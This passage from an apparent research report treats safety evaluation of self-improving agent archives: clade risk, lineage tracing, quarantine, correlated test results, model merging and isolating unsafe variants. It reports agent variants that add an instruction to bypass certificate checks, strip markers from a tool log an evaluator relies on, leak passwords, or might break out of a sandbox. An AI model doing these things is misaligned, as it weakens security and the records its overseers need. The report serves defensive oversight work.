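Testing the descendants is also harder for safety than for coding ability, because harm is much rarer than success on a coding benchmark. The estimate used for CMP pools all the results in a clade, which works reasonably well for scores near 50 per cent but can hide a risky variant when harm is rare. If nine variants have a 1 per cent risk and one has a 16 per cent risk, the pooled rate is only 2.5 per cent when each variant gets the same number of runs. Using the highest measured rate instead can make safe clades look dangerous. If ten variants all have a true risk of 1 per cent and developers test each one 60 times, there is a 73 per cent chance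 that at least one has a measured rate of 3.3 per cent or more.

Clade risk also grows with the number of descendants. Suppose each descendant has a 2 per cent chance of being a dangerous variant with a risk of 16 per cent, and otherwise has a risk of 1 per cent. The clade risk is then 1.9 per cent with three descendants and 5.8 per cent with 19. In an archive of 40 variants where parents are chosen uniformly at random, the tenth variant stored has three descendants on average, and the second has 19. A fixed limit of 5 per cent would therefore tend to reject early variants just for being early.

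Comparing clades of equal size would avoid this. Pu and colleagues recommend testing a change to an improvement procedure with paired continuations, which are two runs that start from the same state and get the same tasks, permissions and budget. Developers could adapt this design by building the same number of descendants from a child as from its parent. They would then learn whether the latest modification made the clade more dangerous, though they would still need enough descendants to see a rare harm.

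### The value depends on the search

Clade risk, like CMP, is not a fixed property of a variant, because it depends on how the search picks parents. Suppose one search would reach Z from X in 60 per cent of runs and otherwise build nothing riskier than X. The clade risk of X is then

0.6 × 16% + 0.4 × 2% = 10.4%

If another search picks parents with a strong bias towards high scores and would reach Z in only 10 per cent of runs, the figure is 3.4 per cent. With a 5 per cent limit, the variant passes in this search, although it fails in the first. Developers who change the rule for picking parents would therefore have to judge the whole archive again.

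Later gates affect the result too. A perfect gate with a 5 per cent limit would keep Z out of the archive, and no stored descendant of X could exceed the limit. If the gate passes 2 per cent of variants like Z, and the search produces ten of them from Y, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one gets through. The expected highest risk among stored variants in the clade is then about 6.2 per cent. Clade risk is therefore most useful for finding parents that will keep producing dangerous children for a gate to catch.

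Developers could make a rough forecast without building any descendants by estimating a variant's tendency from its observed harm and competence, as described earlier. This would stop this lineage at X, but it would miss any danger that arises from later modifications. Developers could easily check the estimate by running X on a stronger language model, which might raise its competence immediately.

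### Finding the ancestor that introduced a fault

Tracing starts when a variant fails a test or causes harm. Developers follow the archive's records back along the lineage and run the same test on the ancestors. If a fault stays in the lineage once it has appeared, they can test the ancestor in the middle, then repeat this in the half that must contain the change. For a lineage of 16 modifications, four tests are enough to find the modification that introduced the fault.

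The result of searching for the first failure depends on what the test measures. In the four-variant example, W, X and Y pass a check with a 5 per cent limit and Z fails it, so the search identifies the change from Y to Z, which only restored competence. If developers quarantined Z alone, barring it from release and from having children, X and Y could still be used as parents and produce more variants like Z.

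If developers instead look for the first jump in estimated tendency, they find it at the change from W to X and would quarantine X and all its descendants. But ancestors with a weak tendency take more runs to test. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful run, developers need 18 runs of Z but 149 of X.

They can avoid most of that work by undoing the suspected change in a copy of Z. If the change raised Z's tendency and the copy stays as competent without it, the copy's tendency should return to 1 per cent and its harm rate should fall from 16 to 0.8 per cent. About 30 runs would usually show the difference. This works only if later code does not depend on the change.

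Sometimes harm results from a combination of edits made at different points in a lineage. In the earlier password example, testing each ancestor would identify the edit that attached the notes file to public bug reports, because the leak began there. Quarantining the variants that have both edits stops the leak, but variants that only save passwords in the file could acquire the other edit again. Developers would have to repair the password edit too, or add a test for the combination.

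### What to quarantine and what to release

A quarantine can remove a large part of the archive. In the archive of 40 variants discussed earlier, the second variant's clade contains 20 variants on average. Some of these may be safe because a later modification removed the fault. Developers can quarantine the whole clade immediately, then release the variants that pass a test for the fault. This avoids both continued use of faulty variants and unnecessary loss of safe ones.

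Gong and colleagues recommend selective quarantine of this kind. They also stress that developers should keep untested and unavailable descendants separate from those that have passed a test. Otherwise, an unexamined variant could look the same as a clean one.

The fault may also have spread outside the clade, because variants in *Hyperagents* can copy from the whole archive. A family tree of parents and children would not show this copying. Gong and colleagues suggest a provenance graph, which also records when a variant reuses another's code, learns from its data or merges with it. The graph shows only where a fault could have spread. Two variants may share a fault because one copied it from the other or because the same language model made the same mistake twice, so developers still have to test whether the fault spread by the suspected route.

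The *Hyperagents* experiment shows that removing the cause of an insecure instruction may not remove the instruction. Pu and colleagues recount that the problem began with benchmark tasks that used self-signed certificates, which a secure program would normally reject. The part of a variant that proposes changes responded by adding a permanent instruction to bypass certificate checks, and that instruction remained after the benchmark was replaced.

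To measure this kind of persistence, Gong and colleagues propose introducing a known fault, letting the system build on it, and then removing the source while keeping everything derived from it. Developers can then test what remains of the fault. After a repair, they should let the system resume modifying itself, because a fault that is absent just after the repair may return several versions later.

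### Four units of evaluation

Tracing and comparison with a reference version need different measurements. Gong and colleagues group these measurements under four units: states, accepted updates, trajectories and lineages. Their "trajectory" follows one system through successive versions, so it is the closest of the four to a lineage as defined here. Their "lineage" follows a fault into everything derived from its source, which is closer to a clade but also includes copies and merged versions. The table applies the four units to the lineage from W to Z.

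| Unit in Gong and colleagues | What developers measure | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| State | The risk of one version | Z causes harm in 16% of runs |
| Accepted update | The change in risk between consecutive versions | Y to Z adds 12 points |
| Trajectory | Peak risk, time to failure, duration of unsafe behaviour and time to recover | Risk peaks at 16% and first exceeds 5% at the third modification |
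| Lineage | The reach, depth and delay of a fault | The tendency in X affects two descendants, extends two generations and goes undetected for two modifications |

Reach is the number of affected descendants, depth is how far the effect extends along a line of descent, and delay is how long it takes someone to first detect the effect. If Y had five children like Z instead of one, reach would rise from two to six while depth stayed at two. High reach means developers have many variants to quarantine. High depth means the fault has survived many rounds of modification. A long delay suggests that the usual tests are poor at finding the fault.

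These figures should be reported with the number of untested descendants. Suppose X had two more children, one that passed the test and one that nobody tested. The reach would still be two, but out of three tested descendants, and the fourth descendant's result would be unknown.

Gong and colleagues compare consecutive versions under one fixed evaluator and environment, so that a stricter judge or a harder set of tasks does not look like a change in the agent. They also distinguish the rate of harm from the number of incidents. An agent that runs twice as often may cause twice as many incidents without becoming less safe.

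Pu and colleagues propose a strict criterion: a run fails if it violates any mandatory requirement at any scheduled assessment, even if the first and last versions pass. The lineage described earlier, which gained an unrestricted command tool and then restricted it, would fail because its middle variant had an 8 per cent risk. That verdict is right if the middle variant was in use, since it could already have caused harm. But if the middle variant only ever ran in a secure sandbox, the criterion is too strict for deciding whether to release the final one.

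### Comparing an evolving run with a frozen one

A rise in risk along a lineage does not prove that self-modification caused it. The tasks may have become more dangerous, or a company may have updated the language model behind the agent. Gong and colleagues therefore compare an evolving run with one in which developers have frozen a particular kind of update, such as writing to memory. Both start from matched configurations. After h further steps, the effect of the updates is

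Γ = E[g(evolving) − g(frozen)]

where g is the chosen measure, such as the rate of harm. Suppose the rate rises from 1 to 4 per cent in the evolving run and from 1 to 2.5 per cent in the frozen one. The updates then account for 1.5 points of the difference, and something that affected both runs accounts for the other 1.5. These are single invented results, and a real estimate would need repeated runs.

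Developers can give both runs an identical sequence of tasks or let each run's actions influence which situations it encounters next. The identical sequence isolates how the updates change an agent's behavior in the same situations. The interactive version also includes new situations that an agent creates for itself, for example by gaining access to more files. Developers searching for hidden dangers probably need the interactive version, because identical tasks could miss harm that arises only from those new situations.

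Such controls are still uncommon. Pu and colleagues cite a review of 114 studies, 26 of which claimed to improve an improvement procedure. Only four of the 26 compared the earlier and later procedures from identical starting points with matched budgets, so there is little evidence on whether the later procedures are better. Pu and colleagues found even less evidence on whether systems stay safe when these procedures are used repeatedly.

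### Rules on accumulated change for medical software

Regulators of medical devices already have to decide when a series of small updates needs a new review. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) advises manufacturers to compare each changed device with the most recently cleared version. If the cumulative effect of all changes since then could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer should apply for a new clearance. Otherwise, it can proceed without one but has to document the change.

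Checking a lineage means comparing the current version with a reference version, because ten updates that each look minor next to the previous one can still require a new review together. Manufacturers should also assess simultaneous changes separately and in combination, which could catch some pairs of edits that are harmful only together.

FDA considers individual changes as well as their accumulation. A change intended to significantly affect a device's safety is likely to need a new submission immediately, even if the manufacturer is trying to make the device safer. A self-improving search could similarly require a full test whenever a modification touches a safeguard or the records an evaluator relies on, however recent the last full test was. That rule could have led to a closer look at the DGM variant that removed the markers from its tool log.

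Each version the agency clears becomes the new reference, and clearance still depends on equivalence to a predicate. The guidance therefore limits unreviewed drift between clearances, but drift can continue across successive clearances. The guidance is advisory, although submitting significant changes is a legal requirement.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's proposal to let manufacturers update software under rules agreed in advance has since become the predetermined change control plan, which the agency approves along with the device. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected impact.

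FDA's detailed advice in the 2024 edition of that guidance comes close to a full lineage check. FDA advises manufacturers to compare each modified device with both the original and the last modified version. Comparing it with the original reveals slow drift, while comparing it with the last version reveals a recent loss that the first comparison would miss. Missing such losses was the weakness of the Baseline policy in the simulations by Feng and colleagues. FDA also advises manufacturers to explain how the changes affect one another and describe their cumulative impact.

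US law also guards against building on unreviewed changes. A manufacturer that uses a device with a change control plan as the predicate for a new device must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. A modified version can serve as a predicate only after the agency has cleared it in a later submission. The equivalent rule for an archive would be that a variant can become a reference version only after a full test, however many quick checks it has passed.

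Such plans would not easily fit an open-ended search. Manufacturers have to specify the changes in advance, and a significant change outside the plan is likely to need a new submission. Nobody can list the edits that a DGM-like system will propose, although developers could list the components it is allowed to edit and the tests that every edit must pass.

Experience with these plans is also limited. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices were not using the plans. In August, FDA (2026) was still seeking comments on how to assess the risk of devices based on generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards.

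### The EU AI Act and developers' own triggers

Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a high-risk system will need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change, made after the system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment do not count, which resembles the US approach.

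The initial assessment is a fixed reference, but the definition refers to "a change" and doesn't say how to add up many small ones. A provider could therefore compare each of ten updates with the one before and find that none affects compliance. Under the safer reading, the provider would compare the tenth version with the one initially assessed. Neither this definition nor the US rules would normally apply to variants that stay inside a search, because both concern products that a company sells or puts into use.

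Some AI developers have set numerical triggers for repeating their own safety tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a new comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed this way. It defined "notably more capable" as a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their frameworks, so these figures may not be current.

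Anthropic's trigger compared a model with the last fully assessed one, so a series of small gains could still set it off. But both companies used capability and time as stand-ins for risk. In the four-variant example, the dangerous change from W to X reduced capability, so it would not have set off a trigger based on capability. A time-based trigger would also work poorly for a search that can make dozens of modifications in much less than three months. Running a full test after a set number of modifications would track the search more closely, with an earlier test if a short check finds harm or an edit changes a safeguard.

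## What would it mean to check the whole archive?

An archive check measures things that cannot be measured from a single variant or lineage, such as how many variants share a fault and how likely the search is to build on one of those variants next. These figures can change while every variant's own test results stay the same. They help developers decide which variants to retest, merge or isolate, but developers cannot use them to clear a particular variant for release.

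### Four figures for one archive

Suppose the risk limit is 5 per cent and an archive holds 50 variants, of which 48 have a true risk of 1 per cent and two have a true risk of 8 per cent. The highest risk is 8 per cent, the share of variants above the limit is 4 per cent, and the average risk is 1.28 per cent. Developers can also measure how far a trait has spread, such as the share of variants that carry a certain edit. Gong and colleagues recommend similar measures for groups of adaptive systems, along with measuring the diversity of the systems' strategies. They warn that aggregate results can hide a vulnerable subgroup.

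The chance that the next parent is unsafe also depends on the selection rule. In this example, the safe variants all score 70 per cent on the search's task. Twenty-four of them have no children, 23 have two and one has three. The two unsafe variants have no children. The table compares four rules. One is the rule that Zhang and colleagues use in *Hyperagents*, with the same steepness as the DGM's rule.

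| How the search picks a parent | Chance of an unsafe parent if the pair score 80% | Chance if the pair score 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| DGM formula | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| *Hyperagents* formula | 9.7% | 3.3% |
| Always the best variant | 100% | 0% |

Within each column, the variants stay the same from row to row. A stronger preference for high scores makes an unsafe parent more likely if the unsafe pair score higher, perhaps because they skip confirmations, and can make one less likely if they score lower. The DGM formula, however, picks the lower-scoring pair slightly more often than a uniform draw would, because they have no children yet. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, also warn that selecting for usefulness can retain unsafe updates, but they do not claim that usefulness and safety are necessarily opposed.

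Small differences between rules add up over several draws. If the pair score 80 per cent and the archive stays the same, the chance of at least one unsafe parent in ten draws is 34 per cent under uniform choice, 48 per cent under the DGM formula and 64 per cent under the *Hyperagents* formula.

Developers could calculate the selection weights for past runs. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) recovers each agent's parent and test results from the released logs of six runs in the DGM experiments. Risk is still missing, and someone would have to measure it by rerunning the stored variants.

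### When the average rises but no variant changes

The average risk can rise even if no variant becomes riskier. In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) proves this for a population of agents that copy themselves, where a riskier type that reproduces faster can push the average over a limit. The same can happen in an archive, though more slowly.

In the archive of 50, suppose each unsafe variant is twice as likely as a safe one to become a parent, and every child inherits its parent's risk and advantage. If the search stores every child and follows its average course, the number of unsafe variants grows with the square of the number of safe ones. When the safe variants have quadrupled from 48 to 192, the unsafe ones have therefore grown from 2 to 32. The archive then holds 224 variants, and its average risk is

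(192 × 1% + 32 × 8%) / 224 = 2%

A population that replaced all its members each generation would reach this average in two generations. The archive never discards its safe variants, so it has to grow about four and a half times as large to reach it.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues more generally, by analogy with Simpson's paradox in statistics, that agents may each meet safety requirements while competition moves the population toward unsafe behaviour. If the population is judged by its average risk, it can fail while every variant passes only if its limit is stricter than the limit for each variant, because an average cannot exceed the highest value being averaged. Agents that interact could also cause harm together that none would cause alone, but most variants in a DGM-like archive never run together.

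### A healthy average does not clear the released variant

If the two unsafe variants score 80 per cent, releasing the highest-scoring variant means releasing one with an 8 per cent risk, even though the average risk across the archive is only 1.28 per cent.

Testing the archive more widely does not solve this. If developers run each variant 20 times, the 1,000 runs are enough to estimate the archive's average risk to within about 0.4 percentage points (one standard error). But only 20 of those runs involve the chosen variant, and a variant with an 8 per cent risk of harm per run has a 19 per cent chance of completing 20 runs without harm. Developers still need to test that variant fully before releasing it. One unsafe variant in the archive does not make a well-tested safe variant unfit for release.

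### Fifty passes are not fifty independent results

Related variants can share a fault, because children inherit their parents' code. A test that misses the fault in one variant will probably miss it in the others. Fifty passes from related variants can therefore provide much less evidence than 50 independent results.

A standard formula for correlated results gives a rough estimate of how much less. Suppose developers test n variants for a certain kind of fault, each result has variance v, and every pair of results has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

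[nv + n(n − 1)ρv] / n² = (v/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The average of m independent results has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of tests:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

| Correlation between variants | 10 variants | 50 variants | 500 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.02 | 8.5 | 25 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large the archive grows. If 50 independent results include no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If those results have a correlation ρ of 0.1, the rate could be as high as about 30 per cent. This second figure is approximate because the formula matches the variance of an average, not the probability of seeing no failures.

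Nobody has published this correlation for the safety of variants in an archive, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often. Two Llama models, one built from the other, agreed 97 per cent of the time. More accurate models also agreed more, so a search that improves its variants might also make their mistakes more alike. These are agreement rates, so developers cannot use them directly as values of ρ.

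Correlation also affects which variants are worth testing. Suppose the archive consists of five separate branches of ten variants, with a correlation of 0.5 within each branch and none between them. Testing one variant from each branch gives five independent tests. Testing the other 45 variants adds the equivalent of only about four more, for a total of about nine. A developer who can test only a few variants should therefore start with one from each branch.

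If tests of this kind share a blind spot, running more of them cannot remove it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the starting variant has a fault that all its descendants inherit. Half of such faults never show up in the test, and the other half show up in 20 per cent of tests. After ten passed tests, the probability of a fault falls to 5.8 per cent. After 50, it is still 5.3 per cent, because almost all the remaining risk comes from faults the test cannot reveal. A different test that always reveals half of these undetectable faults would lower the probability to 2.7 per cent after a single pass.

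Correlation also changes how wrong approvals are spread across runs. If 50 variants each have a 2 per cent chance of a wrong approval and the errors are independent, 64 per cent of runs contain at least one. If all 50 pass or fail together, only 2 per cent of runs contain any, but each of those runs contains 50. The average is one wrong approval per run in both cases.

### Merging two approved variants

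So far, every child has had one parent. A search can also combine code or model weights from two variants, as sexual reproduction combines genes. Biologists call this recombination.

Recombination can help a population cross a fitness valley by joining mutations that arose in different individuals, but it can also separate them again. *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations* (Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, 2010) works out when each effect dominates for a trait that needs two mutations. The recombination rate r is how often offspring inherit the two genes from different parents, and s is the fitness advantage of having both mutations. Crossing is usually fastest when r is about half of s. Once r is well above s, recombination breaks up the successful pair faster than selection can spread it.

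In one of their examples, with 100 million individuals and single mutations that were slightly harmful, the best rate made crossing about 20 times faster than no recombination, while frequent recombination made it about 200 times slower. The delay comes from a factor of roughly

e^(Nδ²/s)

where N is the population size and δ is the fitness cost of one mutation alone. The exponent is 5 in this example. It would be 50 in a population ten times larger, which in practice could never cross the valley.

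An archive avoids this problem because it keeps the successful combination even if a later merge separates the two edits. It therefore needs a different calculation, which is this report's own. Suppose 5 of 50 variants carry one useful edit, another 5 carry a second, and the search merges two variants at random. Of the 1,225 possible pairs, 25 bring the edits together, a chance of about 2 per cent. If the search instead modifies one random variant, it picks a carrier of either edit 20 per cent of the time and then has to invent the missing edit. If it invents that edit in 1 per cent of those cases, the overall chance is 0.2 per cent. Merging is then about ten times faster, but the advantage disappears if the search can invent the missing edit in 10 per cent of cases.

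The same 2 per cent applies to harmful combinations. In the earlier password example, five variants might save passwords in a notes file and five others might attach their notes to public bug reports. All ten could pass every test, but merging one from each group could create a variant that publishes passwords. Developers can see this danger only by looking across the archive, where they can count the variants that carry each edit and work out how often a merge would combine the two.

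Merging also uses up the margin between full tests faster. Suppose two variants are each three modifications away from a reference version with a 1 per cent risk, and each modification adds at most one percentage point. Each parent then has a risk of at most 4 per cent. A child that combines all six modifications could reach 7 per cent even if the modifications do not interact, so it needs a full test although both parents are within the limit.

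### Evidence from merged models

Researchers have tested merged weights more than merged agent code. Developers often give a language model a new skill by adding the weight changes that a specialist model learned in training. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, tested 120 such merges, built from three base models, two skills, four methods and five mixing strengths. They measured how often each merged model gave harmful answers to the same 400 requests. The rate was nearly the same for all four methods but differed greatly between base models.

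Mistral already gave harmful answers to 48 per cent of requests, and adding a harmless mathematics skill raised the rate to more than 50 per cent. Qwen and Llama started at 20 and 17 per cent. Ma and colleagues found that the same skill appeared to make these two models safer mostly because of how the study's judges scored copyright requests.

They then tested smaller samples with attacks that adapt to the model. The harmful rate for Qwen's mathematics merges rose from 10–24 per cent to 28–38 per cent, while Llama's stayed at 12 per cent or less. The fixed requests had made the merged Qwen and Llama models look about equally safe. Qwen's base model had the same weakness before any merge, with its rate rising from 24 to 48 per cent under the adaptive attacks. The Qwen merges therefore shared a blind spot, because they inherited a weakness that the fixed test largely missed.

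*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that merging tuned models back towards their untuned bases lowered their safety scores on a toxicity test to around the base level and hardly changed their hazardous knowledge. The paper argues that such a merge is inherently at least as safe as the base, but its tests of two models cannot establish this in general. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary merges were about as safe as their parents, but merges of deliberately altered models gave harmful answers to 71.9 to 85.4 per cent of requests.

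Ordinary merging therefore does not usually cause a collapse in safety, but the approval of both parents is not enough to approve the child. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that merged models can show unsafe behaviour that neither parent had. Merged code may be less predictable than merged weights, because a single line can connect two features that were harmless apart. Developers should check any merged variant at the gate as a new variant, and to trace its faults they have to follow the lineages of both parents.

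### Delete, bar or isolate

When an archive check finds an unsafe variant, developers can delete it, keep it but bar it from having children, or let it have children in isolation. Deletion is the simplest and prevents anyone from running the variant by mistake, but developers lose an example they could use to check whether a new test detects the fault. They can keep the example by storing a sealed copy outside the search, where no other variant can read it. Either way, the search loses every solution it could have reached only through that variant.

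Evolutionary computation has a well-studied alternative for searches with constraints, such as a maximum weight for a bridge. Solutions that meet all the constraints are called feasible, and the rest infeasible. Many searches subtract a penalty from an infeasible solution's score, but nobody knows how to set the size of the penalty from basic principles. A very large penalty in effect deletes infeasible solutions, while a very small one lets high-scoring infeasible solutions fill the search. Subtracting risk from a variant's score would create the same problem.

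Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008), in *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*, instead keep two populations, one of feasible solutions, which meet every constraint, and one of infeasible solutions, which don't. FI-2Pop selects feasible parents only by their score and infeasible parents only by how close they are to meeting the constraints. It tests every child and assigns it to a population based on the result, whichever population its parents came from. Infeasible solutions can therefore add to the feasible population, but only through children that meet every constraint.

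Kimbrough and colleagues followed one typical run on a problem with seven variables, four of which could only be 0 or 1. The best combination of those four appeared in the feasible population in generation 20, then disappeared. It reappeared in the infeasible population in generation 26 and became more common there. Throughout the run, infeasible parents produced about three feasible children per generation. By the end, the search had matched the best known solution.

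This is one run on one problem, so it shows how the method works but not how often it helps. In earlier papers by Kimbrough and colleagues, FI-2Pop had beaten standard ways of handling constraints. In one case it needed more than 2,500 generations to find any feasible solution, and a search that deleted infeasible solutions would have had no solutions to build on until then. The method is less useful when the best solution is far from the boundary between feasible and infeasible. They suggest that deletion may work better when good solutions near the boundary draw the search away from a better one further inside the feasible region.

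*Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (2021), which searches for formulas that fit data, uses FI-2Pop partly because it needs no penalty and little extra computation. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes a version for archives, FI-MAP-Elites, which keeps one archive of feasible solutions and one of infeasible ones, and takes parents from each in turn.

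A self-improving system could use the same design, with the safety limit as the constraint. The earlier variant with an unrestricted command tool would go into the isolated archive, and its safer child could then join the main one.

Alternating between the two archives when choosing parents would be a poor choice for safety, because half of all parents would be unsafe, compared with 3 to 10 per cent under the two weighted formulas in the archive of 50. Developers could draw from the isolated archive much less often, and would also have to decide what to select for within it. *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation* (2022) proposes choosing infeasible parents by the expected quality of their children, weighted by the chance that those children are feasible. For agents, this could favour a very risky variant with capable descendants, whereas FI-2Pop's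 original rule would favour the variant closest to the safety limit.

If the search merges variants, its mating rules matter too. *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search* explains that FI-2Pop allows mating only within each population, while another method, Two Sexes, requires one feasible and one infeasible parent. Separate mating is safer for agents because no approved variant then receives code directly from one that failed.

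### The danger of running unsafe variants

The comparison with FI-2Pop has a serious limit, because an infeasible solution in an FI-2Pop search is usually a set of numbers that does nothing while the search breeds from it. But an unsafe agent has to run to modify itself, and its children have to run to be tested.

Suppose a variant has an 8 per cent risk of taking a harmful action on each run, and it has 100 children in a sandbox. Each child takes one run to write and 60 to test, and is as risky as its parent. That makes 6,100 runs and about 488 harmful actions. If the sandbox fails to contain one harmful action in 1,000, the chance of at least one escape is about 39 per cent.

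Two changes would make isolation safer. Developers could have a safe variant rewrite the unsafe one's code, so that the unsafe variant never runs as an editor and can't write its own habits into a child. The starting variant wrote every edit in a DGM comparison run, which shows that this can work, although Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered the final score. Developers could also run the safety test first and stop at the first harmful action. Each child could then take at most one harmful action before being rejected, which would cut the chance of an escape over 100 children to less than 10 per cent.

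The right choice depends mainly on the type of harm. Isolation is reasonable for a variant that deletes files, because developers can give it a disposable copy of the files. It is a bad choice for a variant that tries to break out of its sandbox or steal passwords, because the sandbox may fail to hold it. Developers should keep only a sealed copy of that variant and accept losing any descendants it might have had.

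Even a child that passes the gate may later become unsafe. Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing the descendants of a faulty variant or on testing them after the system resumes changing itself. Until more evidence is available, developers should treat a variant taken out of isolation as a likely source of the old fault and keep testing its children for that fault.
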